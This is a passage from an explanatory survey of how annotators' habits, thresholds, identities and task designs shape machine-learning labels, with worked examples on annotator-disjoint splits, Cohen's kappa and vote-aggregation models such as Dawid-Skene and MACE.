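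The next experiment used annotator-disjoint splits, in which no annotator contributes to both training and test data. For each dataset, Geva and colleagues held out each of the five most active annotators in turn, then five groups of five less active annotators. They compared accuracy on each held-out set with accuracy on a random split of the same size. The table gives the differences in percentage points, from lowest to highest.

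| Dataset | One very active annotator held out | Five less active annotators held out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −13.5, −5.8, −0.9, +3.1, +8.2 | −23.3, −19.4, −14.7, −13.7, −12.4 |
| CommonsenseQA | −3.8, −2.8, +1.6, +4.2, +7.7 | −9.5, −6.1, +1.6, +1.8, +6.5 |
| MNLI | −3.0, −2.5, +0.8, +2.9, +4.6 | −4.6, −1.5, −1.1, +0.5, +2.5 |

Accuracy fell for all five groups in OpenBookQA, by 12 to 23 points. These are the study's most striking results, but each group wrote only about 44 to 131 questions, or 0.8% to 2.4% of the dataset. The differences in accuracy had standard deviations of 5.5 to 8.5 points over nine repetitions. Repetition also cannot average out chance differences in the questions each group wrote, because the held-out questions stay the same. Still, accuracy fell so much in every group that chance is unlikely to explain all of the drops.

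The CommonsenseQA groups were just as small, and only one of the five differences was larger than its standard deviation. The MNLI results are much more precise because a typical group wrote about 6,000 examples. The MNLI differences are small, some positive and some negative.

### Unfamiliar or just difficult?

Performance may drop on an annotator-disjoint split because the model has not learned the new annotators' habits, or because those annotators write harder questions. If they write easier questions, this can hide a real loss caused by the change in annotators.

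To test whether a held-out annotator's questions were simply hard or the model lacked experience of that annotator, Geva and colleagues moved 10%, 20% or 30% of the annotator's examples into the training data, removing others to keep its size constant. Accuracy should rise quickly if the model lacked experience of the annotator, but change little if the questions were simply hard.

Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all five of the most active annotators in both OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, and hardly at all in MNLI. For the least active of the five in OpenBookQA, 30% was only about 108 examples. Accuracy rose even for annotators on whose examples the model had already done better than on a random split, so the lack of a drop in the previous experiment did not mean that their habits were irrelevant.

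This check is the study's best evidence that the model depended on knowing the annotator, but Geva and colleagues ran it only on single annotators, so it doesn't establish how much of the 12- to 23-point drops for groups came from the difficulty of their examples. The added examples may also have taught the model both an annotator's style and their favourite topics. Relying on either would hurt performance on examples by new authors, but only style would be irrelevant to the task.

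Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *What Gives the Answer Away?*, found similar patterns in TVQA, a set of 152,545 multiple-choice questions about television clips. They gave the language model RoBERTa the questions and answer choices but no video or subtitles. It picked the right answer from five choices 48.9% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. With the answer choices alone, it was right 46.6% of the time.

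They then took the ten most active annotators and tested the model on each one's questions after training it on the other nine's. Accuracy was 2 to 21 points lower for nine of the annotators, and 23 points higher for the other, than the 50.6% the model scored when all ten contributed to both the training and test sets. But this compares one annotator's questions with an average over all ten, so the differences could reflect how hard each annotator's questions were as well as the model's unfamiliarity with that annotator. Yang and colleagues also trained models on a single annotator's questions and tested them on other questions by the same person, which gives a better comparison for four of the annotators.

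| Annotator | Accuracy after training on the same annotator | Accuracy after training on the other nine | Reported change from the 50.6% average |
|---|---|---|---|
| w118 | 90.0% | 73.8% | +23.2 |
| w14 | 64.5% | 48.9% | −1.7 |
| w24 | 31.4% | 30.5% | −20.1 |
| w313 | 24.6% | 30.0% | −20.6 |

The two largest reported drops, for w24 and w313, now almost disappear or reverse. These two annotators' questions were hard to guess even for a model trained on their own examples. The apparent gain for w118 becomes a loss of 16 points, and w14 shows a similar loss. The comparison is rough because the amounts of training data differed, but it changes which annotators seem to have distinctive habits.

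Another way to control for difficulty is to test the model before it has seen any of the pool's work. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, asked annotators to write hypotheses that would fool existing models, and reserved some annotators for the test set. They called the resulting difference negligible. However, their results include models trained with and without the new data:

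- BERT trained only on SNLI and MNLI scored 19.8% on the whole test set and 19.9% on the part by reserved annotators.
- After training on the new data as well, it scored 50.5% on the whole test set and 46.3% on the reserved part.

Across the four models trained on all the new data, the gap was 3.1 to 5.1 points. This understates the difference between familiar and unfamiliar annotators, because the whole test set includes the reserved part. Before training, the models scored at or below the 33% expected from guessing, so those scores are weak evidence that the two parts were equally hard. Still, annotator bias would produce a gap that appears only after training on the other annotators' work.

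None of these tests can detect habits that all the annotators share. If everyone in the pool copies a phrase from the instructions, the reserved annotators will copy it too, and accuracy on their examples will stay high.

### Language models as authors

Developers now often use language models to write training and test examples, and these models have recognisable habits too. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In further tests, accuracy barely fell when the words were shuffled, and it stayed above 90% when another model had rephrased the texts. Outputs from the same model were hard to tell apart even when they were produced with different sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses words.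 Examples written by a single model are therefore much like the work of one very productive annotator, whatever settings are used.

These habits can reveal the answers even more clearly than human annotators' habits do. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) gave three models the instructions that SNLI's annotators had received and had them rewrite part of the dataset. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions. The table gives the accuracy of BERT classifiers that were given only the hypotheses.

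| Author of the training text | Tested on human text (SNLI) | Tested on Llama-2 text | Tested on Mistral text | Tested on GPT-4 text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama-2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

Within each column, where the test text is the same, accuracy is 7 to 24 points lower when the training text has a different author. In the first row, a classifier trained on human text does better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on new human ones, which is why the comparison needs to control for difficulty. GPT-4's text apparently has many of the same patterns as human text, and has them more consistently. In an expanded version of the study, *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), Proebsting and Poliak also found some of the same gender stereotypes in the human-written and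 model-written text.

A model may also have an advantage on tests it wrote. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in four less common languages. All three models then translated the texts into English, and an independent program scored the translations. On average, each model ranked between 0.09 and 0.24 places higher among the three on its own texts than on the others'. When the model that wrote the texts also judged the translations, its advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places.

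Writing style may be the smaller part of this advantage. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) estimated how much of it came from style, from the choice of questions, and from wrong labels that a model repeats when it takes the test. Wrong labels accounted for 67% of the advantage in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, while style accounted for 15% and 9%. The estimates for the choice of questions used another language model in place of human labels.

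These studies show that model-written data have strong authorial habits, but none of them repeats Geva and colleagues' annotator-disjoint test on human-written questions with a large current model. Some evidence suggests that accuracy would drop less with such a model. When Parmar and colleagues trained models only on examples that followed the instructions' pattern, accuracy on other examples was 8.6 points lower for the base version of the T5 language model and 4.4 points lower for the large version, averaged over six datasets. Even T5-large, with 770 million parameters, is small by current standards.

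Stronger models also make the results of partial-input tests harder to interpret. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer options without the question. All did better than guessing, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on a set of school science questions. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes relied on superficial clues but often tried to reconstruct the missing question. When a model used this strategy and answered a science question correctly, its reconstruction matched the original 83% of the time. These correct answers may reflect knowledge of science rather than of annotators' habits.

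### How to test a dataset

The following procedure combines these experiments and controls for their main weaknesses.

1. **Record who wrote what.** Keep an anonymous ID for each author, together with the premise or fact they started from and the instructions they saw. Ask about chatbot use, because two people who rely on the same model may share its habits. Proebsting and Poliak cite an estimate that 33% to 46% of annotators on one summarisation task had probably used a language model.
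2. **Hide the essential part of the input.** Train a simple classifier on only the hypotheses or answer options, and compare it with always choosing the most common answer. For each frequent word w and label l, calculate count(w, l)/count(w), the share of examples containing the word that have that label. Proebsting and Poliak treated shares of at least 0.8 as give-aways.
3. **Try to identify the authors.** Train a classifier to predict the ID from the text. Repeat the test on examples about the same topic, so that subject matter doesn't pass for style.
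4. **Add the IDs to the input.** If accuracy rises on a random split, knowing the author helps to predict the answer.
5. **Build several annotator-disjoint splits.** Hold out different groups of annotators and compare each with a random split of the same size. Keep examples based on the same premise or fact on one side of every split. This precaution differs from the practice in *Beyond Demographics* (2025), where annotators only judged texts and the same text could appear on both sides. Use enough examples, since at 50% accuracy the 95% margin of error is about 15 points with 44 questions and 5 points with 400.
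6. **Control for difficulty.** Set aside a fixed test set from the held-out annotators. Train once with some of their remaining examples and once with the same number from other people, keeping the total constant. The difference in accuracy on the fixed test set measures the value of knowing those annotators.
7. **Look for habits that everyone shares.** If hiding the input reveals clues but holding out annotators makes no difference, compare the wording with the examples in the instructions. Then recruit new annotators, give them different examples, and test the model on what they write.

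## When annotators judge examples written by others

In many datasets, annotators label existing comments, scans or patient records, so their habits don't affect the inputs. A model can still learn those habits from the labels, because annotators use different thresholds for the same label and pay attention to different things.

### Two thresholds for the same comments

Suppose the severity of comments is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Group A calls a comment toxic if its severity is above 0.5, and group B does so above 0.7. They disagree only about comments between 0.5 and 0.7, which make up 20% of the total. A model that copies group A perfectly scores 100% on A's labels and 80% on B's. Its errors on B's labels are all false alarms, and they make up two out of every five comments it flags.

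More labels from group A cannot raise the model's 80% accuracy on group B's labels. A model that calls comments toxic above a threshold t has an accuracy of 1 − |t − 0.5| on A's labels and 1 − |t − 0.7| on B's. With few training labels, t might happen to be 0.55, which gives 85% accuracy on B's labels. More labels from A then move t closer to 0.5, and accuracy on B's labels falls toward 80%.

In general, a method that aims to reproduce the first pool's labels can't agree with the second pool more often than the two pools agree with each other, unless some of its errors happen to match the second pool's labels.

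Labels from group B are more useful. If the model outputs an accurate estimate of severity instead of a verdict, a developer can move the cut-off until the model flags the same share of comments as group B, which is 30%. B's labels for a random sample of 200 comments would estimate that share to within about six points 95% of the time, so accuracy would usually reach at least 94%. This works because both groups rank the comments in the same order. If they disagree about which of two comments is worse, moving the cut-off isn't enough.

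AUC, a common measure of classifiers, depends only on how a model ranks comments. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so moving the cut-off doesn't affect it. If accuracy falls on a new pool's labels but AUC doesn't, the likely cause is that those annotators use a different threshold for toxicity.

When a new pool of annotators labels the test set, the measured error combines the model's mistakes with disagreement between the two pools. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, review studies in which models lost up to about 30 points of F1 when tested on a different hate-speech dataset. The datasets came from different platforms and used labels ranging from "racism" to "toxic". Experts labelled some of them and crowd workers labelled others. We therefore can't tell from the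 size of the drop alone how much of it a better model could avoid.

A developer can estimate how much a change of annotators affects a model's score by asking both pools to label some of the same examples. The rate at which the pools agree is the score a model would get on the new pool's labels if it copied the old pool perfectly. Annotators within a pool also disagree, so the developer needs the agreement rate between two sets of annotators from the same pool as a baseline. If those two sets agree on 83% of examples and the two pools agree on 80%, the change of pool accounts for only about three points of disagreement. The developer can also train a second model on the same number of labels from the new pool and compare both models on the same test examples.

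### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement can look high simply because one label is common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected if each annotator kept the same mix of labels but assigned them at random. In the threshold example, group A calls 50% of comments toxic and group B calls 30% toxic. By chance they would agree on 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7, or 50%, of them. They actually agree on 80%, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6.

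If the thresholds were 0.75 and 0.95 instead, the groups would still agree on 80% of comments. But they would call only 25% and 5% toxic, so chance agreement would rise to 72.5% and kappa would fall to 0.27. Plain kappa also ignores how far apart two labels are, so on a five-point scale a one-point disagreement counts as much as a four-point one. Fleiss' kappa extends kappa to more than two annotators.

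### Eleven consultants, eleven models

In *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making*, Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when different experts label the same training data. Eleven intensive-care consultants in Glasgow each graded the patient's condition in the same 60 cases, from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each case was a snapshot of six measurements: adrenaline, noradrenaline, the concentration of oxygen the patient was breathing, blood oxygen, blood pressure and heart rate.

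The researchers trained a separate random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on each consultant's labels. They then ran all 11 models on 2,600 cases from a hospital in Bern, Switzerland. Half came from the last hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the last hour before a patient died there.

The average kappa between two models' grades was 0.255, and pairs ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. This average counts as "minimal" agreement on one common scale, though a similar value counts as "fair" on another. The models agreed slightly more about the patients who died (0.28) than about those discharged alive (0.21).

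Consultants C2 and C8 show how individual habits carried over. The table compares the grades they gave in Glasgow with the grades their models gave in Bern.

| Consultant | Grade C: consultant | Grade C: model | Grade E: consultant | Grade E: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C2 | 3.3% | 1.4% | 10.0% | 11.2% |
| C8 | 36.7% | 12.5% | 1.7% | 1.5% |

The gap in the use of the middle grade shrank from 33 points to 11, perhaps because the Swiss cases came from the two extremes. Even so, C8's model used that grade about nine times as often as C2's. The labels from C2 and C8 were among the easiest to predict on held-out Glasgow cases, which suggests that each consultant applied a fairly consistent rule. The consultants also seemed to weight measurements differently. For grade A, the most important measurement was oxygen concentration for C2 and noradrenaline for C4, so different thresholds on a shared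 scale cannot fully explain their differences.

The tiny training set is the study's main weakness. C2 gave grade C to only two patients, and C8 gave grade E to only one, so a single labelling mistake could have changed what a model learned about a grade. The study did not measure this instability, for example by checking how often two models agree when trained on one consultant's labels for different cases. Some of the disagreement between models may therefore come from the shortage of data rather than the consultants' judgement.

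The Swiss records also contained no severity grades, so the researchers used outcomes instead. They counted A as correct if the patient left alive within the hour and E as correct if the patient died. The models' accuracy was low by this measure. For example, C1's model gave grade A to only 337 of the 1,300 patients who left alive. But a stable patient may stay longer than an hour, and a gravely ill one may recover, so the low accuracy is weak evidence about the quality of the models' grades.

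The average kappa of 0.255 measures agreement between the models' grades, so it doesn't depend on treating outcomes as a measure of severity. In a later test, the researchers combined each patient's grades over five hours to predict discharge or death. Looser cut-offs raised the average kappa from 0.33 to 0.59 for patients who died, so agreement between experts' models depends partly on how finely the task divides the scale.

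### Annotation style in medical images

Segmentation means marking which parts of an image belong to an object, such as a lesion in a brain scan. Lesions caused by multiple sclerosis fade into healthy tissue, so annotators have to choose where the edge is. The usual measure of overlap between two annotations is the Dice score, which is twice the shared volume divided by the sum of the two volumes. If one annotator marks a lesion of 100 units and another marks only the innermost 70, the Dice score is 2 × 70/(100 + 70), or 0.82, even though both found the lesion.

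*Rethinking Generalization* (Nichyporuk, Cardinell and colleagues, 2022) uses data from six clinical trials of multiple sclerosis, with 390 patients from each. Expert annotators had corrected outlines produced by a computer program. Every trial used about 80 scanners, and the researchers reprocessed the scans until their brightness was almost indistinguishable between trials. The remaining differences were therefore mainly in the labels. The table gives Dice scores for four of the trials, which cover relapsing-remitting (RRMS), secondary-progressive (SPMS) and primary-progressive (PPMS) disease.

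| Model trained on | Tested on RRMS-A | Tested on SPMS-A | Tested on SPMS-B | Tested on PPMS-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRMS-A | 0.784 | 0.776 | 0.681 | 0.646 |
| SPMS-A | 0.778 | 0.782 | 0.679 | 0.647 |
| SPMS-B | 0.691 | 0.686 | 0.730 | 0.693 |
| PPMS-B | 0.669 | 0.663 | 0.682 | 0.742 |

On the same PPMS-B scans and labels, the PPMS-B model scored 0.742 and the RRMS-A model 0.646. Nichyporuk and colleagues found that the trials grouped by version of the labelling process, including its software. Disease type doesn't explain the pattern, because the SPMS-A model did almost as well as the RRMS-A model on RRMS-A but clearly worse than the SPMS-B model on SPMS-B.

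More data helped only when the styles matched. A model trained on all six trials had six times as much data as a single-trial model, but it scored lower on five of the six test sets. On RRMS-B, for example, the score fell from 0.779 to 0.754. Pooling only the three trials with similar styles raised it to 0.794.

The researchers also trained one network on all six trials, with a small set of adjustable numbers for each trial's annotation style. It scored 0.744 on the PPMS-B scans with the PPMS-B settings and 0.667 with the RRMS-A settings. Because the scans and the rest of the network were identical, this drop is strong evidence that much of the gap between trials came from annotation style rather than a failure to recognise lesions.

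Each scan had only one outline, so the study couldn't directly compare two styles on the same patient. More recent work has modelled individual annotators. In *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (2026), four networks each learned from a different annotator's outlines, and each did best on that annotator's outlines. *Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates a shared prediction for each image from each annotator's bias and variability. Its calibration was better than a leading method's, and its accuracy was about the same.

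### Dialect and offensiveness

African American English (AAE) is a group of dialects that many Black Americans, though not all, and some other people speak. Some words that are harmless among its speakers sound rude to outsiders. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two collections of tweets that crowd workers had labeled. In one, which had about 25,000 tweets, the estimated probability that a tweet was in AAE correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive".

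A classifier trained on this collection wrongly flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of the inoffensive tweets in English more typical of white users. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on AAE tweets, at 94.3% against 87.5%. Annotators had labeled more than three quarters of the collection "offensive", and an even larger share of the AAE tweets, so wrongly flagging the few inoffensive ones lowered accuracy only slightly. The test labels came from the same annotator pool, so any biased labels counted as correct.

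Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets. With all five, the classifiers predicted abuse more often for tweets in African American English (AAE). But this doesn't show that the annotators were responsible, because researchers often collect tweets for these datasets by searching for slurs, which may favour different kinds of tweets in each dialect.

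Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets, collecting five judgements of each tweet in each of three conditions. Some annotators saw only the tweet. Others also saw its likely dialect, and a third group was told to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for AAE tweets.

| Information given to annotators | Could offend someone | Offends the annotator |
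|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first row are statistically significant except the one for dialect in the last column. The tweets were the same in every condition, so the change came from the annotators' judgement. However, the annotators may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three quarters of them were white. The researchers didn't train a model on the new labels, so the experiment doesn't show how much a classifier would improve.

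Newer work has found the same problem. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that a widely used classifier's average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a related case, in which a toxicity-scoring service rated many prominent drag queens' Twitter accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

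Using language models as annotators doesn't remove the bias. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations. Eighteen rated texts in AAE as more toxic on average, and all 19 rated them as less professional. The average gap was much smaller for toxicity (0.09) than for professional tone (0.77). *Rejected Dialects* (2025) looks for similar biases in the reward models that score chatbots' answers during training.

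### Identity and beliefs

One possible remedy is to recruit annotators from the groups that comments are about. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) used three pools of American annotators who identified as African American, as LGBTQ, or, in the control pool, as neither. Five annotators from each pool judged each of 25,500 news comments, producing 382,500 sets of ratings. A third of the comments were chosen for mentioning African Americans and another third for mentioning LGBTQ people.

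The three pools gave very similar ratings overall. The control pool's odds of giving a more toxic rating were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool and 0.986 times those of the African American pool, and the second difference could easily be due to chance. The gaps were larger for threats, where the odds ratios were 0.820 and 0.714.

Two groups of annotators can give similar ratings on average and still judge particular comments in opposite ways. One commenter pointed out that a killer was black and the victims were white, ending with "Jus' sayin'". All five African American annotators called this toxic, but none of the control annotators did. The votes were exactly reversed for a sarcastic remark that someone was not "brown enough" to be called a terrorist. Goyal and colleagues chose these examples from the comments with the largest differences, so they are not typical, but they show a kind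 of disagreement that moving a threshold cannot resolve.

On about 12% of comments, the average rating from each identity-based pool differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. The identity-based average was higher about as often as it was lower. With only five annotators on each side, some gaps of this size arise by chance. If half of a pool would call a comment "toxic" and half "not toxic", two random groups of five from that pool will differ by at least a point about 11% of the time. Most comments split annotators less evenly than that, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole 12%, but the study doesn't report how often two groups from the same pool differ this much.

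Comments that mentioned identity made up 71% of the comments with large differences and about 49% of those with none. This could be because the experience of belonging to a group affects judgement, or because comments about identity are harder for everyone to judge.

Goyal and colleagues then trained a BERT model on each pool's labels and tested all three models on existing datasets. The table gives their AUC scores.

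| Test set | Control pool's model | LGBTQ pool's model | African American pool's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck, a set of hate-speech tests | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The model trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels was the best on two test sets and the worst on the third, so the pool that seems to give the best training labels depends on the test set. AUC doesn't depend on the classification threshold, so different thresholds alone are unlikely to explain this. But people outside the three pools labelled all three test sets, so the results don't show how well each model predicts the other two pools' judgements.

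Annotators' beliefs may affect their labels more than their identity does. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and answer questions about their attitudes. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs tended to rate posts hostile to Black people as less offensive (r = −0.51). Black annotators rated these posts as more offensive than white annotators did, but by a modest 0.30 standard deviations.

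For AAE posts, the study found no reliable difference between Black and white annotators. Only five of the 15 posts were in AAE and 13% of the annotators were Black, so the study could have missed a small difference. In a second study, with 571 posts and 173 annotators, more conservative annotators rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist. These associations were weak, but they suggest that a racially balanced pool can still lean towards one set of beliefs.

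### Instructions and screen design

The same people may also give different labels if the task is presented differently. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 American annotators to one of five screen designs. All saw the same definitions and examples, and under each design, three annotators judged each of 3,000 tweets.

| Screen design | Offensive language | Hate speech |
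|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Separate screens for each tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the lowest rates of both labels. Annotators could choose both, but some may have saved effort by choosing only one. In the last two designs, annotators saw the whole set of tweets twice and may have grown tired. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Kern and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which 46.6% of tweets counted as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

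Kern and colleagues trained BERT models on the labels from each design and tested them on the labels from every design. For offensive language, the models trained on single-screen labels did worst on the combined test set. Their balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets) was 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for models trained on labels from the other designs. But models did no better on labels from their own design than on labels from the others, which suggests that they had not each learned a distinct labelling rule.

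One possible reason is that the models made too many other errors. The share of hate speech differed by at most 6.7 points between designs, while balanced accuracy for hate speech was only about 70%. A ceiling set by the annotators matters most when a model is close to it. Training may also have smoothed out some of the differences between designs. On a scale similar to kappa, agreement between designs on hate speech was 0.48 to 0.60 for the annotators' majority labels and 0.75 to 0.84 for the models' predictions. Some of the disagreement in the labels would have occurred anyway, because each design had different annotators.

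*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) shows that language models are sensitive to task design too, a question Kern and colleagues had left open. It used seven models to label 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs, with three runs of each. Median agreement was 0.91 between runs of the same design (Fleiss' kappa) and 0.76 between designs (Cohen's kappa). The models' labels varied more between these designs than human annotators' labels did between five versions of a task. Rerunning a prompt, labelling more tweets with it or keeping only the answers a model was confident about did not reveal this variation. A developer has to try several reasonable designs to measure it.

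## Combining several annotators' labels

Developers who collect several votes on each example usually combine them into one training target. They can count the votes, or estimate how reliable each annotator is and weight the votes accordingly. Both approaches remove careless mistakes, but can also remove the judgement of a minority that applies a different standard.

### Counting votes

A majority vote gives each example the label that most of its annotators chose. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *To Aggregate or Not?*, give a formula for how often the result is wrong. Suppose each of K annotators, where K is odd, independently picks the wrong one of two labels with probability ρ. The majority is then wrong with probability

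Σ C(K, i) ρ^(K−i) (1 − ρ)^i, summed over i from 0 to (K − 1)/2

Here i is the number of annotators who are right, and C(K, i) is the number of ways to choose them. Voting reduces an error rate of 20% to 10.4% with three annotators and 5.8% with five. If annotators are wrong more often than right, voting increases the error rate, for example from 60% to 64.8% with three annotators.

The same arithmetic applies when annotators disagree on principle. In the earlier two-threshold example, a comment with a severity of 0.6 is toxic by group A's standard but not by group B's. If 70% of the pool belongs to group A, a randomly chosen annotator calls this comment toxic with probability 0.70. A majority vote among three annotators does so with probability 0.784, among five with 0.837 and among eleven with 0.922. The exaggeration described earlier therefore grows as developers collect more votes.

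With very many votes per comment, the gold labels would be identical to those from a pool made up entirely of group A. They would not show that 30% of the annotators disagreed about a fifth of the comments.

A vote share avoids this exaggeration. For the contested comment, it averages 0.70 no matter how many people vote, but it is imprecise when there are few votes. Three annotators from this pool all call the comment toxic 34% of the time, so about a third of such comments look uncontroversial.

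Wright and Augenstein (2025) describe two variants in *Aggregating soft labels from crowd annotations improves uncertainty estimation under distribution shift*. One, the softmax method, replaces each vote count n with eⁿ before calculating the shares, which leaves some probability for labels that nobody chose. With two possible labels, a unanimous vote of three becomes 95% instead of 100%. But the result depends on the margin in votes, so a split of seven to three becomes 98% instead of 70%.

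The other variant, Wawa, weights annotators by how often they agree with the majority. If the majority always sides with group A, A's annotators get a weight of 1 and B's get 0.8, because B disagrees on a fifth of the comments. The weighted share for the contested comment is then 0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.8), or 0.74. Group B's votes count for less on every comment because B's standard is in the minority.

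### Estimating each annotator's errors

The best-known model of annotators' errors comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often different observers made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the true answers. Their model gives each annotator a confusion matrix, a table of how likely the annotator is to choose each label for each possible true label. It estimates the true labels along with the matrices.

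Expectation maximisation (EM) alternates between two steps. The M-step estimates each annotator's confusion matrix from the current guesses about the true labels, and the E-step uses the matrices to improve those guesses. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure".

Suppose two annotators from group A and one from group B label ten comments.

| Comments | Both A annotators | B annotator | Vote share for "toxic" |
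|---|---|---|---|
| 3 severe | Toxic | Toxic | 1 |
| 2 contested | Toxic | Not toxic | 2/3 |
| 5 mild | Not toxic | Not toxic | 0 |

One round of EM, starting from the vote shares, goes as follows:

1. **Count the expected true labels.** The vote shares add up to 3 + 2 × 2/3, or 4.33 toxic comments, which leaves 5.67 harmless ones. The prior probability that a comment is toxic is therefore 0.433.
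2. **Estimate the confusion matrices (M-step).** The A annotators flagged all of the expected 4.33 toxic comments, and the B annotator flagged 3 of them, or 69%. Each A annotator also flagged 0.67 of the 5.67 harmless comments, a false-alarm rate of 11.8%. The B annotator had no false alarms.
3. **Update the true labels (E-step).** For a contested comment, multiply the prior by the probability of each vote. If the comment is toxic, this gives 0.433 × 1 × 1 × 0.31, or 0.133. If it is harmless, it gives 0.567 × 0.118 × 0.118 × 1, or 0.0078. The probability that the comment is toxic is 0.133/(0.133 + 0.0078), or 94%.

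A second round raises this to 99.9%. The estimates converge to no errors for the A annotators and two missed out of every five toxic comments for the B annotator, even though all three applied their own standards without error.

If the pool instead had one annotator from A and two from B, the probability for the same comments would fall to 8% after one round. The "true" label therefore depends on who was hired. The E-step multiplies the votes' probabilities as if the annotators erred independently, so it treats the votes of two people who share a threshold as separate evidence.

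GLAD, as Wright and Augenstein describe it, adds the difficulty of each example. Annotator a labels example i correctly with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−αₐ βᵢ))

where αₐ is the annotator's ability and βᵢ is how easy the example is. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1 and 55% of the time when β is 0.1. Dissent on a hard example therefore counts less against an annotator. But the model has one difficulty per example, shared by everyone. A comment can look difficult because two groups disagree about it, even if every annotator finds the decision easy.

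MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) allows for careless annotators. With probability θₐ, annotator a gives the true label. Otherwise, the annotator ignores the example and picks a label by personal habit, such as always clicking "not toxic". If the contested comments count as toxic, the B annotator's votes fit this description perfectly, with θₐ at 0.6. MACE would model a careful annotator with a higher threshold for toxicity as one who, 40% of the time, clicks "not toxic" without reading the comment.

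Wright and Augenstein compared these methods' labels with reference labels. The table gives accuracy, then log-loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. Lower log-loss is better.

| Method | Textual entailment | Parts of speech | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | 91.88%; 0.355 | 79.85%; 1.004 | 78.38%; 0.462 |
| Dawid and Skene | 92.75%; 0.323 | 78.72%; 1.325 | 75.60%; 0.900 |
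| GLAD | 92.62%; 0.235 | 80.07%; 1.174 | 77.65%; 0.940 |
| MACE | 92.50%; 0.291 | 80.02%; 1.261 | 78.13%; 0.988 |

The three models beat vote shares on textual entailment, where experts provided the reference labels. On toxicity they were less accurate and had about twice the log-loss. The toxicity votes came from Goyal and colleagues' annotators, and the reference was the majority vote of a separate, unrestricted pool. The toxicity column therefore measures how well one pool's merged labels match another's.

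The worked example suggests why the log-loss was so high. If the second pool calls a contested comment harmless, a vote share of 67% for "toxic" gives a loss of 1.1, while the 94% estimate from one round of EM gives 2.9. Log-loss also rose for parts of speech, where experts provided the reference, so overconfidence is not limited to subjective tasks.

### When a minority judges differently for good reason

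Dawid and Skene's model, GLAD and MACE all assume that each example has one true label and that any different label is an error. This is reasonable when some annotators misread an X-ray, but not when speakers of a dialect know that a phrase is harmless and outsiders find it rude, because the model will lower its estimate of the speakers' reliability and give their labels less weight on other examples too.

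*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) modifies MACE so that each example has a separate true label for each group of annotators. A contested comment can then be toxic for group A and harmless for group B, and annotators lose credibility only when they disagree with their own group.

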